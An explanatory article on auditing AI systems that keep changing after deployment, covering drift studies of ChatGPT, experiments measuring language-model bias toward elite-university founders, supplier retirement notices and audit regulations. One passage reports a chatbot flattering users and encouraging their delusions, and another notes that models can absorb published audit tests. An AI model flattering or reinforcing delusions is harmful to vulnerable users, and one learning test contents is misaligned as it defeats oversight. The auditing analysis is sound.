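# Auditing AI systems that are retrained and shaped by user feedback

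## What an AI audit measures, and what changes after it

An AI audit systematically tests an AI system against a stated claim or standard, and other people rely on the result. An auditor might check whether a hiring tool rates men and women alike, or how often a video platform shows harmful material to children. The practice takes its name from financial auditing, where an accountant examines the books for a year that is already over. An AI system, by contrast, usually stays in use after the audit, and its developers, suppliers and users keep changing it.

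Every audit involves a system, a standard, an auditor, an organisation that answers for the system, and somebody who relies on the result. The choice of standard can determine that result. COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms (people marked as likely to reoffend who did not) fell unfairly on Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in each racial group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to show how two analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has defined fairness beforehand.

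Sources disagree about who may act as an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation under test, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire and who may work for a regulator. *AI auditing* (2024) makes independence part of the definition, but accepts a company's own employees if they are separate enough from the engineers who built the system. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), even an audit by a hired outsider may amount to a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

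Much of what is called an AI audit would fail a strict test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. But over 66% of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures reflect the research literature better than commercial practice.

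Customers, regulators, courts and journalists may rely on an audit's result. They nearly always read it some time after the test, so later changes to the system matter to them.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a mathematical function that developers fit to data. It turns an input, such as a viewing history or a question, into an output, such as a ranking or a paragraph. An AI system is the model plus everything else that shapes what reaches a person, including the data pipeline that feeds the model, the filters that block some outputs, the prompts (standing text instructions) that steer a language model, and the interface. A broad definition also includes the users, because the system responds to what they type or click.

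An audit's findings depend on whether it covers only the model or also the company's systems and development practices. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI charges more in certain parts of town. Their auditor, who has access to the insurer's systems and development practices, traces the problem to old data from a time when many young drivers lived in those districts and reported more accidents. An auditor who tested only the model, against the same old data, might well have passed it.

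What an auditor can examine often depends on their access. Internal teams can usually inspect the model's workings and training data, while outside researchers mostly have to send inputs and study the outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that insiders have the deepest technical access, but outsiders and ordinary users encounter behaviour that controlled tests may never bring out.

A snapshot audit tests one version of a system during one period. The alternative is continuous auditing, which keeps collecting evidence while the system runs.

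### How a deployed system changes after the test

In *AI Impermanence*, a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) call an AI system impermanent if its behaviour changes after assessment. They trace the change to three origins: accident, updates and design. They based these categories on 25 interviews with 26 practitioners and researchers in late 2022, before chatbots were in mass use. Only four of the 26 were assessors or auditors. The study is good evidence of how AI systems change and what worries the people who deal with those changes, but it has no figures on how often an audit result stops being valid.

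Updates are the most visible source of change after an audit. Retraining means fitting a model again, wholly or partly, on newer data and putting the result into service, and many operators do it on a schedule. On 15 June 2021 Zillow, a US property website, released a major update of the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of what a house is worth. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compared the three months before that date with the three months after it. The price range that Zillow displayed around its estimates widened from 22.69% to 24.66%, so a measurement of that range from May was out of date by July. This was a one-off upgrade, and a routine refit would probably change less.

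Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset, often to adapt it to a new task or place. Interviewees told Brecker and colleagues that attempts to extend a system to a new region or process frequently failed, and developers then had to go back to the earlier model. For instance, a translation model may lack the idioms of the new region. The study concludes that a certificate for the original system probably still holds in a similar setting, but needs a stated limit in a different one.

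Many organisations rent their model from a supplier, who can replace it while the customer's own prompts and software stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) deals with fairness audits of language models supplied this way. When the supplier retires a model or redirects requests to a successor, the old audit no longer covers the model in use. The new audit may need to retest both the decisions and the amounts that go with them, because bias can move between the two, and an auditor who rechecks only the amounts could miss it.

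Filters and settings can change while the model stays the same. In October 2023, Microsoft's news service placed an AI-generated poll beside a Guardian article about a woman's death and invited readers to guess the cause. Farley and Lansang recount that Microsoft then deactivated such polls on all news articles. The change was surely an improvement, but it also meant that any earlier test of the polls covered a feature readers no longer saw.

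Some systems are designed to keep learning during use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, picked up abusive language from the people who talked to it, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Systems that learn continuously are still the exception among the organisations that Brecker and colleagues heard about. One reason is that an assessor often has to examine the whole system again after each round of learning, and the next round may begin before that work is done.

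The KIT study uses the term "accident" for changes that nobody at the company intended. The main one is data drift, a change over time in the data a system receives, whether or not the model changes. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, used a model to help deal with out-of-stock products. In March 2020 the pandemic changed how people shopped, and the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%.

Instacart's experience weakens the case for not updating a system. Interviewees said that organisations often avoid retraining for fear of a system "becoming biased along the journey", as one data scientist put it. But a model that is never retrained still has to handle new users and new data. One engineer could not think of "a single use case where the data basis would never change". Brecker and colleagues therefore object to certificates that stay valid until the system changes substantially. They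 seem right to, because such a rule accounts for changes to the system but not for changes in the world the model has to describe.

### What happened at Zillow Offers

The KIT study's leading example is also Zillow, this time its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. According to the study, the pricing algorithm overvalued houses because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market. The company noticed late, lost $304 million and closed the business in November 2021. The record supports only part of this account.

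The closure is correct, though it was the start of a wind-down lasting several quarters. The sum is too low. Zillow Group (2021) announced on 2 November that it had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, for a total of up to about $569 million.

The cause is harder to establish. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which fits the idea of drift. But Zillow had also changed its model with the June update, which was meant to make the Zestimate react faster to the market. Earlier that year, its forecasts had erred in the opposite direction. They underestimated how quickly prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low to win as many houses as it wanted.

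In a complaint summarised by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022), investors alleged that Zillow's managers then added "overlays" that raised its offers above the level its algorithm and pricing analysts had indicated. The alleged increase averaged 4 to 8% between roughly June and August 2021. A later order, among the papers that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, gives the increase as up to 7%. In some markets Zillow had also removed the human pricing expert from the first offer.

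Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed current and former employees, competitors and business partners, and concluded that the problem was less the data or the code than how Zillow used them. The number of homes it bought made things worse. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported, while its renovation contractors fell behind.

The overlays remain an allegation. Stempel (2026) reported the settlement on 28 October 2026 in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, and Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, had not yet asked the court to approve it. A settlement does not establish how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the managers.

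The case is more useful to an auditor when it includes everything that changed. Within about six months, the market moved, Zillow released a new version of its valuation model, human review shrank and, if the investors are right, managers added a mark-up to the model's prices. An audit from January 2021 would have missed all these changes. Even in July, an audit of the model alone would have missed any mark-up, because it was added outside the model.

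### Recommenders, generative models and feedback loops

A recommender system chooses and orders items for each user, such as films, posts or products, usually by predicting what that person will click on or watch. A generative model produces new material, such as text or images, in response to a request. Both can take part in a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence users, whose behaviour then becomes the system's input or training data. In a simple example from house sales, a seller sees an automatic estimate and asks for about that much, a buyer treats the figure as a guide, and the sale price goes into the data for the next estimate. An error in the estimate can therefore influence the sale price that seems to confirm it. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* analyses this loop in a theoretical model. Its Zillow data make plausible, but do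 not confirm, one of the model's findings, that the algorithm becomes overconfident.

These feedback loops matter to auditors because they link changes in users to changes in the system. The users whom the auditor observed in January have since responded to what the system showed them, and the system has learned from their responses.

### A running example

A hypothetical video platform uses a recommender model to pick what each viewer sees next, and engineers retrain the model every week on recent viewing data. An outside auditor tests the system every 1 January, much as New York City requires yearly bias audits of AI hiring tools. The platform claims that at most 1 in 100 of the videos it recommends to under-18s break its rules on harmful content. The auditor measures 0.6 in 100, so the platform passes. About 52 versions of the model serve users over the year, but the auditor tests only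 one, and the next retraining replaces it within a week.

In mid-November a regulator opens the January report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. If this one does, the regulator can learn which version the auditor tested, by what method and against which claim. She also knows that the platform met its own standard at least once, and she has a baseline for any later measurement. If a family complains about something their child saw in the first days of January, the report is direct evidence.

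She knows much less about the recommender now in service. Engineers have retrained it about 45 times since the test. Children have found new interests, creators have uploaded new videos, and the platform may have altered a filter. Each version probably resembles the one before it, since both learned from much of the same data, so the January figure is a reasonable first guess for late January. By November, many small differences may have added up or cancelled out, and a single test cannot show which. The January report would be the same whether the true November figure was 0.3 in 100 or 3 in 100. The period over which an audit result remains a true description of the system in use is called its temporal validity.

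## How long an audit result stays true

Two audit results about the same model, obtained on the same day, can stay true for different lengths of time. In general, the more exact result is likely to expire sooner. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a hiring model prefers graduates of famous universities, and that it scores them 8 points higher on average. If the gap is 5 points in June, the model still prefers those graduates, but the 8-point figure is out of date.

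For models that a customer rents from a supplier, *Auditing a Moving Target* by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich defines temporal validity as the period over which an audit result still correctly describes what the audited identifier returns. An identifier is the name the customer's software uses to request a model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

This definition leaves out data drift. If Instacart's stock model had kept giving the same answers to the same inputs in March 2020, an old audit of those answers would still count as valid, even though the model's accuracy in use had fallen sharply. The advantage of the narrow definition is that an auditor can check whether an audit still holds by sending the same questions again.

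### Early measurements of ChatGPT

In the first half of 2023, many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the two models behind it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

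Within days, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that people were confusing a model's capability (what it can do if prompted well) with its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can greatly change behaviour while leaving capabilities much the same.

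Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version did the division needed to check. The programming result had a similar weakness. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, and nobody had checked the code without them.

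Chen and colleagues revised their study to include composite numbers and to remove the extra text from the models' code. Between versions, GPT-4's accuracy on the prime number task fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. The objection was therefore right about the code and partly right about the primes. An accuracy of 84% is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that every version was equally bad at the task. The critics had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to spot, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

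Most audits measure behaviour, so the distinction between capability and behaviour matters less to an auditor than to someone who wants to know whether AI is getting worse. A company that fed code written by GPT-4 straight into other software had a broken product in June, regardless of what the model was still capable of. Narayanan and Kapoor also made this point.

An overall score can also stay fairly stable while many individual answers change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between versions, but 12.2% of its answers were different. Some of that could be chance, because language models may answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues measured this chance variation on an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0%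 between two runs of the June version.

*ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT over several months, found that ChatGPT's scores changed in steps. Its score on a reading test dropped from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. ChatGPT then stayed stable through May and changed again between June and July. If that pattern is typical, an average lifespan for audit results would be of little use, because a result could stay true for months and then become false within a day.

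More recent models have changed just as abruptly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusion or believe in conspiracies. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the GPT-5 chat model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model still had the same name.

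The comparison used only 14 conversation openings, and its August figures came from an existing benchmark. But the older GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same two months, so a change in the test is a less likely explanation for the change in GPT-5's results. An August audit of GPT-5 would have described nearly the opposite of what users got under the same model name in October.

### Who controls the model, and how widely a bias is shared

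In Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring", when an audit result expires depends partly on whether the audited property belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, for instance because they all learned from similar text. It also depends on whether the organisation responsible for the system or a third party decides when the model changes.

Suppose a recruitment firm downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are available to anyone) and runs it on its own servers. An auditor finds that the model misreads dates in the European format. This finding stays true as long as the firm leaves the model unchanged, and the firm knows when it makes a change.

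Suppose the auditor finds that the same model favours famous universities, as many language models do. The firm still controls the model. If the firm switches to another model, it should expect the preference to remain but will have to measure its size again.

If the firm instead rents the model that misreads dates, the supplier may replace it overnight. The firm then keeps guarding against an error that no longer exists and may miss a new one. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues observed may be a real example, though they tested too few models to show that the August behaviour was specific to one of them.

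In the last combination, the only one Facchini tested, the firm rents its model and the fault is the shared preference for famous universities. The bias persists when the model changes, but the evidence about its size and form is no longer valid.

Running a model in-house does not make an audit result last longer. The video platform from the running example trains its own recommender and still replaces it every week. Because the platform controls the model, someone there knows when the January result stopped describing the current version. Facchini holds that the ordinary audit works when an organisation runs the model itself, but that seems too generous.

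The argument about rented models has three premises:

- A bias shared by a class of models persists when the supplier changes the model.
- Evidence about one model expires when that model changes, whether or not the bias persists.
- Neither the customer nor the regulator can tell from the audit report or the model's replies that this has happened.

Facchini concludes that the customer is accountable for a model the supplier controls, and that the customer's evidence may describe a model the supplier has already replaced.

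The old report is out of date whether or not the new model has the same bias. But because the bias persisted, it is worth testing a supplier's successive models for the same fault instead of treating each as a new case.

### Version drift and product drift

A rented model can change in two ways. One is version drift, in which the supplier keeps the same model but changes how it is served, such as the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same trained parameters but a new safety filter.

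In product drift, the supplier replaces or retires the model behind a name, or redirects requests for it to another model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Suppliers also offer aliases, which are general names that they redirect to different models over time. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at one model in January 2026 and at another in May. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that an alias may expose customers to "silent updates in model behavior" and advises them to request a fixed version. The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 is also an example of product drift. Chen and colleagues tested two dated versions, so their findings apply to customers who used the alias and moved from one version to the other. A customer who had requested the fixed March version would have kept it for a while.

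### The venture-screening experiments

To see how a real audit result holds up over time, Facchini built an artificial investment task. In the prompt, the model plays an experienced venture capitalist and gets a short pitch for a language-learning tool. It must decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name and university change between requests. The name suggests a gender and one of six origins, and the university is either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

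Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 requests per run. Facchini ran the task on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and five weeks after that, sending 248,400 requests in total to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The main measure was the elite premium, the extra money that founders from elite universities received. Facchini uses this premium because it is large enough to track over time, and does not call it unfair.

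Facchini developed the theory, along with the predictions for the first two studies, after collecting the data from both Septembers. Those studies therefore show that the data fit the theory, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Facchini also wanted a property that was present in all the models, so it is less surprising that the premium was widespread. But the first round could not guarantee that the premium would persist in models released a year later.

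#### The same name a year later

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service in September 2026. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. The prompts for GPT-4.1 were identical, character for character, on both dates.

Facchini reports the premium as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values spread:

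d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average than other founders. The amounts had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.47. A year later, the difference was €12,966 and d was 0.37. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the amounts followed bell curves, an elite founder picked at random would have received more than another founder about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

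Facchini measured eight other effects, covering gender, origin and the country of the university. Some changed more than the elite premium did. French names had an advantage of 0.30 over white American names in 2025 and none in 2026. The penalty for a Chinese university shrank from 0.24 to 0.10. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so if nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur about five times in a thousand.

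The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The 5,400 requests use only 36 founder names, and a model's odd reaction to one name repeats in every request that contains it. Facchini therefore ran a stricter test that treats the names rather than the requests as independent observations. Testing nine effects also gives nine chances of a fluke, so the test needs a correction for that.

 After that correction, no single change was statistically significant, including the fall in the elite premium.

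That may reflect the size of the experiment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier drift studies because none states the resolution of its measurement. Facchini does give the smallest changes the experiment could reliably detect. For the elite premium in the stricter test, that was 0.18 even before the correction. The observed fall was 0.10, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change of that size.

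A further test showed that the elite premium was unlikely to have changed by 0.20 or more. So a 2025 report that GPT-4.1 moderately favoured elite founders was still accurate a year later, while a report on French names probably was not.

The cause of the change is unknown. In 2025, Facchini's software did not record which model had answered, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far. Even with a complete log, no one could tell from the answers alone whether the cause was version drift or a silent substitution of one model for another. Facchini therefore claims only that the model name returned something different.

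The five-week repeat gives some idea of ordinary variation. GPT-4.1's premium barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name stayed the same. This change was still significant under the stricter test and its correction, and it is stronger statistical evidence that a single effect changed than anything in the year-long comparison. But during the October run, the model answered at two very different speeds, and its amounts became more scattered. With one repeat per model, Facchini cannot say whether Claude had changed or whether its results vary this much anyway.

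#### When a successor takes over

The second study compared each of the four original models with the one its supplier offered in September 2026. As predicted, the overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. That prediction was fairly easy to satisfy, since suppliers train new models to be different, so the details are more useful to an auditor.

| Supplier | Elite premium, older model | Elite premium, successor | d, older model | d, successor |
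|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

For OpenAI and Mistral, whether the bias grew depends on the unit. Mistral's successor model gave elite founders a smaller advantage in euros, but its amounts varied much less overall, so d more than doubled. An auditor who reports only one of these figures could accurately tell a regulator either that the bias had shrunk or that it had grown.

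DeepSeek's successor showed the clearest change. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. The successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An audit of funded founders alone would have shown the gap in sums falling by more than two-thirds, even though it more than doubled when rejected founders were counted as receiving zero.

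Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. For the other three pairs, the two measurements were a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of anything else that changed in that time. In the OpenAI pair, the difference in the elite premium was no longer statistically significant after correction.

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original task, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. In the third study, six models judged six different pitches, from delivery software to second-hand children's clothes. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically significant in 33. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had the smallest premium overall. This could be an early sign that newer models are losing the preference, or it could be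 specific to that model.

The size of the premium also depended on the pitch. For each of the five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so some of this variation could come from changes during the run. Still, a figure measured on one pitch may be wrong for another within two days, before any supplier announces an update.

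### How much warning suppliers give

Facchini also examined the public documents and contracts of the five suppliers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. The promises about notice were in documentation, which a supplier can edit at any time. One coder, assisted by a language model, classified all 43 passages, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

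| Company | Minimum notice for standard models | What happened to the tested models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice; Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected on 8 October 2026 |

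Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411, and both suppliers gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's own list confirms that it gave notice for GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 and set the shutdown for 14 January 2027. Its policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given. The same list shows a full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. The two shortfalls show that customers cannot rely on the promised notice, but not that suppliers usually give less than they promise.

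The end date also depends on which company sells the customer access to the model. In mid-2026, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, listed the same GPT-4.1 version for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date.

These documents show that people can sometimes see an audit result expire, most easily when a provider retires the model. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire and publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. At Mistral, a request for a retired model fails with an error. Redirects are harder to notice because the old name still works. Google's changelog announced the redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it took effect. Version drift is the hardest to see. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes happen but does not date them, and Anthropic's promise to keep fixed versions stable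 excludes infrastructure, safety filters and default settings.

A notice period only has to be long enough for someone to repeat the audit. It does not have to cover the full year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool, though Facchini stresses that none does. Facchini's first round sent 21,600 automated requests to four models in a single day, so three months' notice would have been ample. An audit that needs outside experts, interviews and a new contract could easily take longer than that. After a redirect without warning or an undated change in how a supplier serves a model, even the one-day audit would come too late unless someone was already repeating it.

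## Why audit rules and standards lag behind deployed systems

Although a deployed model can change overnight, most rules on AI audits either follow the calendar or leave the timing to the company.

### What four rules say about timing

| Rule | What it covers | How often | If the system changes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias in automated hiring tools | An audit within the year before use | No new audit required |
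| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | An independent audit and a risk assessment at least once a year | New risk assessment before a critical new function |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A three-year certificate with yearly check-ups | The organisation follows its own procedures |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | High-risk AI systems | Monitoring throughout the system's life, with no set interval | The provider follows its own monitoring plan |

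Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each group, then divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors usually use past hiring data, so one audit may combine results from several versions of the tool.

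The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the act. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems. They must repeat this assessment every year and before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

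Of the four rules, Article 34 ties a new check most directly to a change in the system. But the company assesses the risks itself and initially judges which functions are critical. If the video platform from the running example were large enough to fall under the act, it would probably have to reassess its risks before introducing autoplay for under-18s. It probably would not have to do so before a weekly retraining, although a year of retraining could change what children see more than autoplay would.

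ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A certificate does not describe individual models, so an organisation can keep it after replacing every model it uses. Customers therefore learn little from it about how a particular model behaves.

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to continuous auditing. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. The article does not specify which measurements to take, how often to take them or which results should cause concern. A separate rule requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

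The EU has also postponed these duties. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it has no practical effect until the new dates.

### The US bank guidance of April 2026

American banks have worked under guidance on checking their models since 2011. The main document, SR 11-7, asked banks to review each model at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), retired SR 11-7. Patomak, a consultancy, lists the yearly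 review among the dropped requirements in its summary, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no interval for validating models (testing whether they perform as expected) or monitoring them. A bank decides when to validate a model based on the model's purpose and method, the available data, and how often and how much the model changes. Similar considerations determine how often the bank monitors the model.

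In some ways this guidance covers change better than Local Law 144 does. Under the guidance, banks should watch for data drift, for instance when their products, clients or markets change, and keep checking models they buy from suppliers. But the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

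A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". These are the models for which a fixed schedule would be hardest to write and old test results least reliable. Banks are to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the regulators would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

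In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave bank examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, testing and internal audit. The OCC (2026) calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly.

The OCC's framework is a sensible response to fast-moving technology, but it is addressed to examiners. It creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner can ask how a bank tests its chatbot after an update, but the framework sets no deadline for the bank to meet.

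### What practitioners told NIST

The most detailed account of why monitoring is difficult is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report, also called NIST AI 800-4, collects the views of researchers and of people who build, sell, use or evaluate AI systems.

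The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025, it held three online workshops, with 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87. The report mentions about 200 outside experts and more than 250 participants in total, but its attendance figures add up to 216.

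The final version has six categories of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether people can understand the system and get good results from it.
- **Security:** whether attackers can break or misuse the system.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
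- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

An audit that covers one category may provide no evidence about another. For example, the venture-screening experiments did not test whether people understood the models' answers or whether attackers could manipulate them.

The study describes what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how common each difficulty is. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are approximate. People who spend an afternoon discussing monitoring probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

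Participants complained that suppliers add features to existing products before customers can work out how to monitor them, and worried that human reviewers could not keep up as systems gained users. Rao and colleagues support the claim that standards age quickly by quoting *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* by Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), who expect a standard written today to be inadequate within a year. The two works therefore count as one piece of evidence for that claim.

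Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as a research gap. One workshop participant said the field was not thinking about them enough. Another asked how to document "interpretive drift", the change in users' behaviour that comes from using a system. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

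But the study uses "feedback loop" loosely. Under the same heading, it discusses how to give the public a say in monitoring and how to compare test results from before and after launch. Both may be good practice, but an auditor couldn't use either to determine whether a recommender and its viewers were changing each other.

The study reports questions about how often to monitor, but no answers. Participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous, whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to events, and how monitoring differs from an audit. One of the papers raised the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluations can stop. So as of March 2026, the US standards agency could not yet tell companies how often to retest a deployed system.

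### Why the rules fall behind

It is hard to base a rule for a whole class of systems, such as hiring tools, on test results that each describe one system in one setting. The bank regulators write that similar models at two banks may carry different risks. A participant in the NIST workshops said their organisation could not easily build one monitoring tool for all its use cases, because each had its own way of calculating metrics.

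Manheim and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a product whose new capabilities take it outside its original class. In less than a year it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then began accepting and generating images. A standard for text chatbots would not have covered the images. Lawmakers can avoid this by writing in general terms, as they did in Article 72, but then each provider has to decide what the rule means for its own system.

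Agreeing on a standard also takes years. Fifteen years passed between SR 11-7 and its replacement. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. When the Commission later proposed postponing the high-risk rules, it gave the missing standards as a main reason.

Even a quickly drafted audit standard could start to lose its value on the day it is published if it sets out its test questions in full. Manheim and colleagues point out that developers retrain many systems on recent public data, so a system may learn the contents of a published test.

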